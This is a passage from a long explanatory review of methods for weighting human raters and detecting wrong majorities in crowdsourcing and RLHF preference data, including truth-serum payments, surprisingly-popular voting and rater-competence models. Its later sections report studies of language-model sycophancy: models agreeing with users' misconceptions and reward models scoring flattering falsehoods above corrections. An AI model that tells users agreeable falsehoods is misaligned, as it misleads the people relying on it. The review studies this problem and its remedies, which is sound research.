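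Raters can also adapt without identifying the gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyze a contract in which the developer pays a bonus to raters who pass a test on gold questions. If each rater's effort were fixed, the randomness in who passes would shrink exponentially as the developer added questions. But when the test becomes more reliable, a rater can put in less effort, aim to score just above the pass mark, and still expect the bonus. Under the best contract that keeps effort at the desired level, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1 / √(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 to 100 gold questions reduces it by a little more than half. The researchers recommend a gold set of a few tens to a hundred questions.

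### A few judgments and an unreliable majority

A developer who uses gold questions to choose between groups of raters, instead of scoring each person, may not need more questions as the crowd grows. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a requester who wants to select the best items from a large collection. A fraction α of the raters, possibly well under half, is reliable. The rest may give any ratings, and may even collude. The requester personally rates a random sample of the items.

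The method depends on reliable raters ranking the items similarly, so that they form one large group. At most 1/α separate groups of that size can exist, and the requester can test each against a few of their own judgments and keep the best. Most pairs of raters have rated no items in common, so an algorithm must first estimate from the overall pattern of ratings which items each rater would have ranked highest.

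Suppose the requester wants the best share β of the items and will accept an average quality that is lower by ε than the true best. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the requester must judge

1 / (β × ε²)

items, and each rater must judge 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴) when there are as many raters as items. For the better half of the items and a loss of 0.1, the requester's share is on the order of 200 judgments, whether the crowd numbers a thousand or a million. The raters' share is much less practical. If a fifth of them are reliable, the formula gives 2.5 million ratings each. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this part of the bound is probably not the best possible, while the requester's part is close to it.

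The requester's own judgments are essential when reliable raters are in the minority. Without them, dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings with the items shuffled, and the requester couldn't tell from the data which group was honest. The guarantee also requires that reliable raters err independently of each other and that, whenever the requester rates one item well above another, reliable raters on average do the same. A rater with ordinary noise meets the second condition even if they match the requester's yes-or-no judgments only 60% of the time. Lay raters in the worked example don't meet it, because they usually prefer the wrong answer on misleading items.

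The same idea can settle the disagreement between a group of lay raters and a group of experts, which votes alone could not resolve. The two groups' majorities differ almost only on the misleading items, which make up a fifth of the total. A random sample of 20 items has a 99% chance of including at least one misleading item, on which the experts will almost certainly be right and the lay majority wrong. The developer can therefore identify the better group by judging the sample correctly. This works only if one group of raters is not misled by the polished answers and the developer can recognize the correct ones.

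## Can confidence or predictions about other raters expose a wrong majority?

Judging even 20 items takes someone who can recognize the correct answers. It would be easier to ask the raters how sure they are of their votes. Moussaïd and Yahosseini (2016), in *Can simple transmission chains foster collective intelligence in binary-choice tasks?*, define a confidence-weighted vote as one in which each answer's score is the total confidence of the people who chose it. In their example, ten people split five to five, and the confidences add up to 2.39 for the correct answer and 2.19 for the wrong one, so the correct answer wins. To overturn a wrong majority, the raters in the minority would have to be much surer than those in the majority.

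### Confidence follows the crowd

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested a simple form of this idea on students at the University of Haifa. Each student answered two-option questions alone and rated their confidence. In the analysis, Koriat paired students with similar scores, adjusted the confidence ratings because some people are always surer than others, and took the more confident student's answer to each question. In the first study, 38 students judged which of two briefly flashed displays contained an odd patch. The more confident answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair.

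Other studies deliberately included misleading items, such as pairs of irregular lines in which the shorter one looks longer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Majority is | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer line | right | 81.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Longer line | wrong | 25.0 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Larger shape | right | 83.3 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
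| Larger shape | wrong | 28.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |
| General knowledge | right | 80.6 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| General knowledge | wrong | 23.1 | 19.2 | 26.5 |

On misleading items, choosing the pair's more confident answer was less accurate than relying on either member alone. The loss on general knowledge could be due to chance, but the loss on lines and shapes combined was statistically significant. Koriat's (2012) *Supplementary Material for When Are Two Heads Better Than One and Why?* also reports confidence on the general-knowledge questions. When the majority was right, students with the correct answer were more confident on average than those with the wrong one (81% versus 67%). When the majority was wrong, students with the wrong answer were more confident (71% versus 66%).

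Koriat proposes that people answer by sampling clues from memory or from what they see, and feel sure when most of the clues support the same answer. People with similar experience draw on much the same clues. If those clues favor Sydney as the capital of Australia, most people will choose Sydney and feel sure of it, while someone who chooses Canberra must set some of those clues aside. Confidence therefore tracks an answer's popularity, and tracks its correctness only when the popular answer is correct.

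Relying on confidence can raise average accuracy while lowering it on misleading items, so a developer could easily miss the harm. Across lines and shapes, the more confident answer was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the better member's on items where the majority was right, and 6.7 points less accurate where the majority was wrong. If a fifth of the items are misleading, the net effect is a gain of 1.4 points (0.8 × 3.4 − 0.2 × 6.7). It becomes a loss only when more than about a third of the items are misleading.

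Letting raters discuss their answers doesn't solve the problem either. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Koriat (2015) had 40 pairs of students judge lines, first alone and then together. On misleading items, the students were right 33% of the time on their own, with an average confidence of 72%. Discussion made them significantly less accurate on these items, and when a pair settled on a wrong answer, its members' confidence rose from 72% to 80%. A second experiment with geography questions, such as whether Lima is west of Miami, showed the same pattern. Koriat notes that discussion works better on problems where someone with the right answer can prove it to the others. Some programming questions are like this, if someone in the group can run the code.

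The less confident answer was the better choice on misleading items, but a developer would have to know which items were misleading. The British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, quoted Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist, asking whether any cue could show in advance that a crowd would get a problem wrong.

### More popular than predicted

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed using people's predictions about others to detect a wrong majority. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method selects the answer whose actual share is higher than its average predicted share, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer, even if only a minority chose it.

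Their main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people know only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. Suppose 60% of people say yes, and 90% would say yes if Philadelphia really were the capital, because nobody would have learned that the capital is Harrisburg. In the simplest model, people know both percentages but not which situation they are in, and they start out thinking the two equally likely.

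Someone who leans towards yes treats that leaning as evidence and puts the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, so they expect 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say yes. For someone who leans towards no, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 and the expected share is 66%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. Only 60% say yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

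The method works here because people who know about Harrisburg also know that others don't. More generally, an answer gets a larger share of the votes if it is true than if it is false. Anyone unsure whether it is true predicts a share between those two, so the average prediction for the correct answer is too low. Prelec and colleagues prove this for two-option questions, assuming an unlimited number of people who reason perfectly from shared background knowledge.

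They also prove that votes and confidence alone are not enough to identify the correct answer. This table shows their example of two questions with identical votes and confidence but different correct answers.

| | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the capital? | No | Yes |
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
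| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets one of them wrong. The predictions differ because they depend on how people would expect others to vote if the correct answer were reversed. In the example, 95% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 17% would say yes if Columbia were not.

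### Capitals, skin lesions and art prices

Prelec and colleagues ran seven studies covering 490 items. Three asked whether each US state's largest city is its capital. The others used trivia, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and 20th-century artworks whose prices gallery professionals and students estimated. Overall, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer.

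On the items with confidence ratings, it made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though that difference could be due to chance. (The paper counts 290 such items, but the three studies that asked for confidence contain 210.)

The improvement varied widely between topics. On state capitals, the method cut errors by 48%, but these questions suit it unusually well because they all involve the same well-known confusion. On trivia, it cut errors by only 14%, even though the researchers chose questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia questions, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. If everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the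 same as the majority answer.

The art study shows that knowledgeable people can form a wrong majority. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 artwork above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional sensibly assumed that expensive pieces are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared assumption again for each person. Comparing the votes with the professionals' predictions of how others would vote lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

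In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on 720 online workers who ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. Even four items have 24 possible rankings, too many for people to predict the frequency of each, so the researchers asked for simpler predictions, such as which item most others would put first, and compared the items two at a time. The method beat conventional voting rules, even where the votes and the predictions were each no better than random guesses. However, turning the predictions into percentages required two settings, which the researchers tuned on questions with known answers.

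Hosseini and colleagues also cite several papers that report success in other fields, but these don't show how often the method fails. Small studies are also a poor way to measure that failure rate. When Prelec and colleagues simulated studies with ideal respondents, each with 30 people and 50 questions, the method's advantage was statistically significant in only about 40% of them.

### Estimating who is an expert

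The surprisingly popular rule picks an answer to one question but doesn't score the raters. The "possible worlds" model in McCoy and Prelec (2017), *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, also scores the raters. In this model, each person receives a private clue, and the correct clue may be rarer than the wrong one. Each person also has an expertise I between 0 and 1, which raises their chance of receiving the correct clue from p to p + I × (1 − p). If someone with no expertise has a 40% chance, someone with an expertise of 0.5 has a 70% chance. The model uses people's votes and their predictions of others' votes to estimate everyone's expertise, the correct answers, and how people would have voted if the other answer were true.

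The model made 27% fewer errors than the majority when applied to the same seven studies one question at a time. When it combined the questions in each study, its expertise estimates correlated at 0.79 with the 220 participants' actual accuracy. When McCoy and Prelec removed the predictions, the model's results were almost identical to the majority vote.

A rival model that used only votes did nearly as well at first, with a correlation of 0.74. It also estimated each person's tendency to answer "true", which helped because many false statements about capitals sounded true. When McCoy and Prelec reversed the wording of half the questions, the rival model's answers were no better than chance in four of the seven studies, while the possible worlds model's accuracy hardly changed. If a developer shuffles which response appears on the left, a model of preference data can't use raters' tendency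 to pick one side to identify the better response.

### What the raters must foresee

Suppose 100 programmers judge the file upload question. Eighty choose the fluent wrong answer and expect 82% of the group to do the same. Twenty see that it addresses the wrong problem. If these twenty realize how convincing it looks and predict that 90% will choose it, the average prediction is 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 90% = 83.6%. The actual share is 80%, below the prediction, so the correct answer wins. But if the twenty think the fault is obvious and predict 40%, the average falls to 73.6% and the wrong answer wins. The correct answer wins only if the twenty predict that more than 72% of the group will choose the wrong one, so they must know that they are in the minority as well as being right.

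The method can't expose a wrong majority when no rater can tell which items are misleading. In the worked example, each lay rater chooses the popular answer 90% of the time, whether or not the item is misleading. A rater who knows this but can't identify the misleading items will expect 82% of the others to agree, the rate calculated earlier for any two lay raters. Raters who choose the other answer also expect 82% agreement, so they predict 18% for the popular one. The average prediction is 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 18%, or about 76%, while the actual share is 90%. The popular answer is therefore surprisingly popular on every item, including the 20% of items where it is wrong.

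The method can never overturn a unanimous vote, which is more likely in small groups. If all five raters of a pair choose the same answer, its share is 100%, and no prediction can exceed that. Prelec and colleagues used groups of 20 to 51 people, except for the skin lesions, where some images had only 12 or 13 judges.

### Paying for honest answers

A rater who wants a particular answer to win can submit a falsely low prediction for it. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme from 2004, discourages this. As Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) set it out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, a rater who gives answer k earns

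ln(actual share of k / average predicted share of k),

plus a second score that is highest when the rater's own prediction matches the actual shares. (The average here is a geometric mean.) In the Philadelphia example with 60% and 90%, the first score is about 0.42 for "no" and −0.20 for "yes". Someone who believes the answer is yes still does best by saying so. Given that person's beliefs, an honest "yes" has an expected score of 0.02, compared with −0.33 for switching to "no".

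Prelec's scheme needs a large group. Later variants work with small groups or do not ask raters to predict others' answers, and a 2005 scheme by Miller and colleagues requires the developer to know the raters' shared background beliefs. All of these schemes reward honest answers even when they are wrong, so the lay raters above would earn a positive score for sincerely choosing the popular wrong answer.

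### Language models as the crowd

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train a language model not to give in to users who push a wrong answer. They sampled a group of responses to each true-or-false question, each with a prediction of the group's answers, and used the truth serum's score as the training reward. Under pressure, the model's rate of changing its answer fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The method needs no answer key, but it draws out the model's existing beliefs, so it would not correct a false belief that the model holds consistently.

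Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Majority Voting* that surprisingly popular voting does not beat majority voting for groups of language models. They prove that it gives the correct answer no larger an expected lead than majority voting does, assuming that the models err independently and are no worse than guessing. They attribute the result to language models having weaker shared biases than human crowds. Another likely reason is that they don't ask the models for predictions, but calculate them from how often the models' answers coincide across many questions. The 82% in the lay raters' example arises the same way. Votes alone can't reveal a shared mistake, so predictions calculated from votes can't either.

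Ai and colleagues' own voting rules beat the majority in tests that included UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, but the voters were again language models. No published trial appears to have asked people who compare chatbot answers to predict one another's choices. Such a trial would need only one more question per pair and would show whether programmers who spot a fluent wrong answer expect their colleagues to miss it.

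## Do these methods work on pairwise preference data?

Most methods described so far compare several raters' votes on the same item, but preference data may contain only one rater's choice for each pair. The developer also wants a reward for every response in addition to a verdict on each pair. The Bradley-Terry formula turns choices into rewards, but it treats all raters alike, so it needs a term for the rater.

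### Adding the rater to Bradley-Terry

Xi Chen and three co-authors proposed Crowd-BT in 2013. In their model, rater s makes the choice that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts with probability η_s and reverses it otherwise:

P(s prefers w to l) = η_s × sigmoid(r_w − r_l) + (1 − η_s) × sigmoid(r_l − r_w).

A rater with η_s = 1 follows the rewards, one with η_s = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η_s = 0 reverses every preference.

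Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use the Boltzmann-rational model instead, which multiplies the difference in rewards by the rater's competence β_s:

P(s prefers w to l) = sigmoid(β_s × (r_w − r_l)).

Here β_s ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, 0 gives random choice, and −1 reverses the preferences. In both models, competence is a parameter, not the probability of being right, which also depends on the pair.

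The two models describe different kinds of bad rater. This table compares a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.8 and a Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 0.57, who are equally likely to choose the better answer when the two answers' rewards differ by 1.

| Difference in rewards | Crowd-BT rater chooses the better response | Boltzmann-rational rater chooses the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
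| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 80% | 97% |

The Crowd-BT rater gets even obvious pairs wrong a fifth of the time, as someone clicking carelessly might, while the Boltzmann-rational rater has trouble only with close calls. The Boltzmann-rational formula is essentially GLAD's, with the difference in rewards as the easiness of the pair. Like GLAD, it cannot represent an item that misleads competent raters.

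Changing the sign of every reward and every competence leaves the Boltzmann-rational probabilities unchanged:

sigmoid((−β_s) × ((−r_w) − (−r_l))) = sigmoid(β_s × (r_w − r_l)).

Crowd-BT has the same label-flip symmetry, since its likelihood is unchanged when every reward changes sign and every η_s becomes 1 − η_s. A developer who trained a chatbot on the reversed rewards would teach it to give the responses that raters liked least. The Boltzmann-rational model also doesn't determine the scale of rewards and competences, since doubling all rewards and halving all competences leaves the likelihood unchanged. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by convention, so the competences they estimate are only meaningful relative to one another.

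### Faces, reading passages and spammers

Rewards and competences are multiplied together in the formula, which makes them hard to fit in one step. Shejole and colleagues use an EM algorithm that introduces an auxiliary variable for each comparison. Once the E-step has computed the expected values of these variables, the function to maximize is quadratic in the rewards for fixed competences, and in the competences for fixed rewards. The M-step alternates between the two. With the rewards fixed, the new competence is

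β_s = Σ d_i / (2 × Σ κ_i × d_i²),

where the sums run over the rater's comparisons, d_i is the current reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and κ_i comes from the E-step. Each d_i is positive when the rater agrees with the current rewards and negative otherwise. Suppose all the differences have size 2 and the rater agrees with the rewards on three pairs out of four. If the rewards stay fixed, and ignoring a term that pulls estimates towards zero, β_s settles at 0.55, the value at which the formula predicts 75% agreement. Competence here is agreement with rewards that come from everyone's choices.

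The algorithm starts every rater at 0.8, which assumes the crowd is mostly right. Shejole and colleagues report the same performance when they start every rater at −0.8. By the symmetry above, that start should exactly reverse the rewards, so something other than the likelihood must be determining their direction.

The method was tested on two sets of human comparisons. In one, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgments about which of two people looked older, and the true ages served as the answer key. In the other, 624 workers made about 11,800 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often each method put two items in the right order.

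| Method | Faces | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Shejole and colleagues' method | 79.2% | 69.6% |

Modeling competence made almost no difference on the faces dataset. Workers who failed gold questions with large age gaps had already been removed from the dataset, so few bad workers were left. Each face also appears in about 55 comparisons on average, which averages out much of the random error. Many of the remaining mistakes probably involve people of similar age, or people who look older or younger than they are. This second group produces misleading items, and weighting workers differently won't correct them because the workers all judge by appearance.

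The benefit was much clearer when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data. Some chose at random, some always favored one side of the screen, and some reversed the right answer. Spammers made up as much as 44.4% of all workers. Plain Bradley-Terry's rankings became much worse, while those from the Boltzmann-rational methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT's.

Suppose genuine workers are right 80% of the time on some kind of pair and reversers are right 20% of the time. With 44.4% reversers, the right answer wins only 53% of the comparisons, so plain Bradley-Terry rates the two items almost equally. But the reversers disagree with the genuine majority on every kind of pair, so a single negative number describes each of them, and the model can reverse their votes.

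A shared mistake leaves no such trace. In the earlier example, lay raters chose the popular answer 90% of the time, and the expert chose it 77% of the time. If all pairs have the same difference in rewards and we set the lay raters' competence to 1, the Boltzmann-rational model gives the expert a competence of 0.55, even though the expert is more accurate. Unlike the injected spammers, who were always in the minority and equally bad on every item, the lay raters are in the majority and are bad only on the items that matter.

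*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* used simulated control tasks to test errors that depend on features of the item. In some of these settings, a leading noise-robust method learned significantly worse.

A developer who knows which feature misleads raters can include it in the model. Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT, a 2019 model in which each choice depends partly on the rewards and partly on listed features that should be irrelevant, such as an item's position on the screen. Position is safe to include because it has nothing to do with quality. Length and polish are harder to handle because a longer answer is sometimes better, and a developer can't tell from the votes how much of the preference for it reflects quality.

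In simulations without reversers, plain Bradley-Terry beat the competence models when each worker had made only a handful of comparisons. With so little data per worker, estimating the extra competence parameters added more error than it removed.

### One label per pair

The same faces and passages appear in many comparisons. Each passage appears in about 50, so its reward is well determined and a worker who misjudges it is easy to spot. A chatbot's response, however, is usually written for one prompt and may appear in only one pair, with only one label.

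If each pair has only one label and each response has a separate reward, the data contain no information about rater competence. The fitted model can give every chosen response a much higher reward than the rejected one, which makes every rater look perfect. For example, if the only rater of the file upload pair chose the fluent wrong answer, that answer gets the higher reward and the rater appears correct.

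A reward model helps because it computes rewards from the text instead of storing one for each response. Training on one rater's choices therefore changes the model's predictions for pairs that only other raters have seen, and the developer can compare each rater's choices with those predictions. But this measures a rater's agreement with the model instead of with other people. If most raters prefer polished answers, the model will learn to reward polish, and an expert who chooses the plain, correct answer will look unreliable.

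Preference datasets often lack the records needed even for this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes the typical dataset as prompts, pairs of responses and a label for which one the rater preferred, often with a timestamp. Rater IDs are not reliably included. Without them, nobody can estimate individual competence, and the Boltzmann-rational model reduces to Bradley-Terry on a different scale. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice, so developers can't measure raters' consistency instead. In the memory study, people judged answers to their own past questions, so there is no reason to expect that any pair had two raters.

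Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapted Crowd-BT to this kind of data. They train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and use its current predictions to judge each label. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability p, the probability that the label is correct is

w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η)).

Each rater's η is then the average of w over their labels. For each label, the training step gives weight w to the recorded choice and 1 − w to the other option.

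Suppose an expert with η = 0.8 chooses the short, correct answer about the file upload. Early in training, p is about 0.5 and w is 0.8. If the model later learns from other raters to favor polish and gives the short answer only a 5% chance, w falls to 0.17, so the expert's label mostly pushes the model towards the fluent wrong answer. The expert's η falls too, which weakens their next label.

Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers raters' true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. Such a model would already give the right answers, so the theorem doesn't help when the model has learned a mistake the raters share. In practice, the method raised two small language models' win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by up to 7.0 percentage points over standard training. It also improved results on MultiPref, a dataset labeled by multiple raters. These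 results suggest that discounting suspicious labels is useful, but a higher win rate doesn't show that the discounted raters were wrong.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues) criticizes standard training for treating pairs that split the raters the same as pairs on which they were unanimous. Its method gives more influence to pairs on which reliable raters agree. This is sensible when errors are random, but raters may also agree on a polished wrong answer, and the method would then give that mistake more influence.

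### Trust, ignore or reverse

The most detailed study of when such a system finds the right direction is *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated experts. Its system, TriTrust, uses the Boltzmann-rational formula to learn a reward network together with a trust value for each expert. It uses an expert's choices when trust is positive, ignores them when trust is near zero, and reverses them when trust is negative. Each expert labels a separate set of pairs, so the shared reward network is the only link between experts.

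TriTrust starts with zero rewards and equal trust in every expert, so the first training step is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The larger group of experts determines which way the rewards move. Experts who agree with those rewards gain trust, and the others lose it. If the network instead starts with large random rewards, the experts who happen to agree with them look reliable before anyone's preferences have influenced the rewards.

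Hosseini and colleagues ran each mixture of experts 200 times and counted how often the learned rewards pointed the right way:

| Simulated experts | Zero rewards at the start | Large random rewards at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

They then tried every mixture of ten experts. Starting from zero, TriTrust was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and it failed when the reliable experts were outnumbered. The method cannot distinguish a reliable majority from a reversed one.

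TriTrust was also used to train simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four experts reversed every preference. The arm succeeded about 85% of the time with TriTrust, compared with 100% when trained on the true reward. A method that filters out individual suspicious labels succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust, and one that treats all experts as equally reliable had a success rate near zero. On a walking task, an expert who reversed every preference was usually more useful than one who answered at random, because reversed labels still carry information. With 500 comparisons from five experts, two of them reliable and two random, the average score was 533 when the fifth was reversed and 263 when the fifth was random.

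TriTrust reverses an expert's preferences only when the expert is consistently wrong. When the bad expert reversed its choices only a quarter or half of the time, TriTrust gave it a trust value near zero or slightly positive. Lay raters who fall for polished answers on a fifth of the items are even further from always being wrong, so they would keep their positive trust. They are also more common than raters who are consistently wrong.

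Hosseini and colleagues prove that rewards and trust values are determined up to sign, scale and a constant if the experts are linked by pairs they have both labeled. Their experiments don't meet this condition. They acknowledge that how much the network generalizes from one expert's pairs to another's depends on the network and the data.

### Specialists and minority tastes

A single trust value also can't describe a programmer who knows JavaScript but not cryptography. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (*The Expertise Problem*, 2022) let β depend on the pair as well as the rater. They simulated four teachers, each with a specialty, who compared clips of a cart balancing a pole or of a walking figure. Sending each pair to the teacher who knew most about it raised the average final score from 396 to 756 on the cart and from 259 to 890 on the walker. The cart scores varied a lot between the five runs,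 so that gain is much less certain.

These figures show the benefit of knowing each teacher's expertise exactly. The program that chose the teachers had access to their true expertise, which a developer would have to estimate. The simulated teachers also only guessed more often the further they were from their specialty, so they never preferred the worse clip more than half of the time. A programmer judging fluent answers outside their field might prefer the worse answer more often than that.

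According to Hosseini and colleagues, the method in a 2025 study by Czempin and co-authors learns context-dependent expertise along with the rewards. It assumes that no rater is worse than chance, and it uses a trusted set of comparisons, a form of gold question, to decide which version of the trained model to keep.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain et al., 2026) splits competence into two parameters. The first, β again, is how deliberately the rater chooses. The second, λ, is how well the rater knows what makes a response good. Each rater has a personal version of the true reward weights, and the lower λ is, the further that version is likely to be from the true weights. The model can therefore represent a rater who chooses carefully but is wrong.

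Suppose the true weights are 2 for correctness and 0.5 for polish, and a rater swaps them. The correct, plain answer about the file upload is better by 1.5, but this rater sees it as worse by 1.5. The rater chooses it 18% of the time with β = 1 and 1% of the time with β = 3, so a more deliberate rater with these weights is wrong more often. In Boltzmann-rational models with a single competence value, a higher β always means more right answers.

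A rater's choices reveal the rater's own weights but not how far those weights are from the true ones, so λ has to come from another source. The model also assumes that raters' weights are centered on the true weights, so the errors of many independently drawn raters would cancel out. But if a crowd overvalues polish, its errors mostly point the same way.

Agnihotri and colleagues mention that, for language models, λ can also be read as how closely a user's preferences match those of the general population. The same value can therefore reflect ignorance or unusual taste. Suppose most raters like code with many comments and one experienced programmer doesn't. In half of the pairs she rates, the responses differ in whether the code works, and she agrees with the majority 95% of the time. In the other half, they differ in how heavily the code is commented, and she agrees 10% of the time. Her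 overall agreement is 52.5%, which is close to chance, so a method with one trust value per rater would largely ignore her, including her judgments of whether the code works. If all of her pairs were about comments, the method would reverse her choices and count them as votes for the style she dislikes.

### Raters who repeat themselves

If raters rarely judge the same pairs, a developer can show a rater the same pair twice and check whether the choice changes. Raters with unusual but consistent preferences pass this test, so their taste isn't mistaken for incompetence. In the memory study, "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

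Raters are often inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in another. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation, so developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting a certain type of person. It is not yet known whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models.

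A repeat test works like a comparison of two equally accurate raters. If the rater's two choices are independent, c² equals twice the rate at which they match, minus 1, where c is again twice the accuracy minus 1. The memory study's overall match rate of 68% would give c² = 0.36 if all pairs were alike. A rater with that c² picks one side of a pair 80% of the time. On a question of fact, the rater's accuracy could be either 80% or 20%, because the sign of c is still unknown.

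In the worked example, lay raters would repeat their choices 82% of the time on both ordinary and misleading items, so a developer couldn't use a repeat test to separate the two kinds of item. The expert would repeat 90.5% of choices. A rater who always picks the popular answer would repeat every choice and be right on 80% of the items. A developer who weighted raters by consistency would give this rater more weight than the expert.

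Ghafouri and colleagues suggest other checks for raters who consistently apply the wrong criterion, such as interviewing them or looking for items that different groups of raters seem to interpret differently. Comparing groups works only if some of the groups understood the criterion. Interviews might reveal a mistake that everyone shares, if the interviewer knows what to ask.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters' judgments may also change with their working conditions. Suppose two replies to a person in distress are equally good, but in half of all sessions strain raises the more soothing reply's reward by 1 relative to the other's. Raters would then choose the soothing reply 73% of the time in those sessions and 50% of the time in the others, or 62% overall. Adding more raters would not bring the overall rate closer to 50%, even if they erred independently, because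 strain pushes them in the same direction.

The idea that strain biases raters' comparisons is so far a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content, not those who compare chatbot answers. A developer could test for this bias by having raters judge the same pairs under different conditions, such as early and late in a shift. Repeating pairs under the same conditions would reproduce any such bias and make the raters look reliable.

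## What do raters get wrong when an answer is beyond their expertise?

The worked example assumed that lay raters choose a polished answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is correct. Researchers can test such assumptions by showing people AI answers that the researchers have checked independently. They need to count how often people accept wrong answers separately from how often they reject right ones. Kabir and colleagues' 39% figure, for example, covers only wrong answers that programmers accepted.

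### Agreeable falsehoods and assertive errors

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether persuasive writing could convince people of a falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They paired a response that corrected the user and explained the mistake with one that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing response persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

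Five crowd workers compared each pair of answers without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions, which the chatbot Claude 2 had rated as most likely to be true. The workers were not the user in the conversation, so flattery can't explain their choices, but some may have shared the user's false belief.

Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic trained partly on human judgments, scored a falsehood above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Both kinds of correction were true, so the added detail probably explains most of the difference in scores.

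Sharma and colleagues also analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the features that best predicted which response people preferred. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, across three datasets, the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

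An assertive tone also hides errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers marked whether each text contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. This table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

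| Tone | Texts with a factual error, according to the researchers | Texts with a factual error, according to the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% |

Even if every error the raters reported was real, they caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive texts, 21% in ordinary ones and 57% in cautious ones. Raters were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they were paid 60 pence per pair of texts, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so raters typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

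Majority voting accounts for part of the shortfall. Hosking and colleagues combined about four verdicts on each text, so an error that only one rater noticed did not count. If raters notice errors independently, raters who each catch 30% of the errors in ordinary texts would together catch about 21%. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations may also contain some bias, since they knew what they were testing.

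### Exam questions

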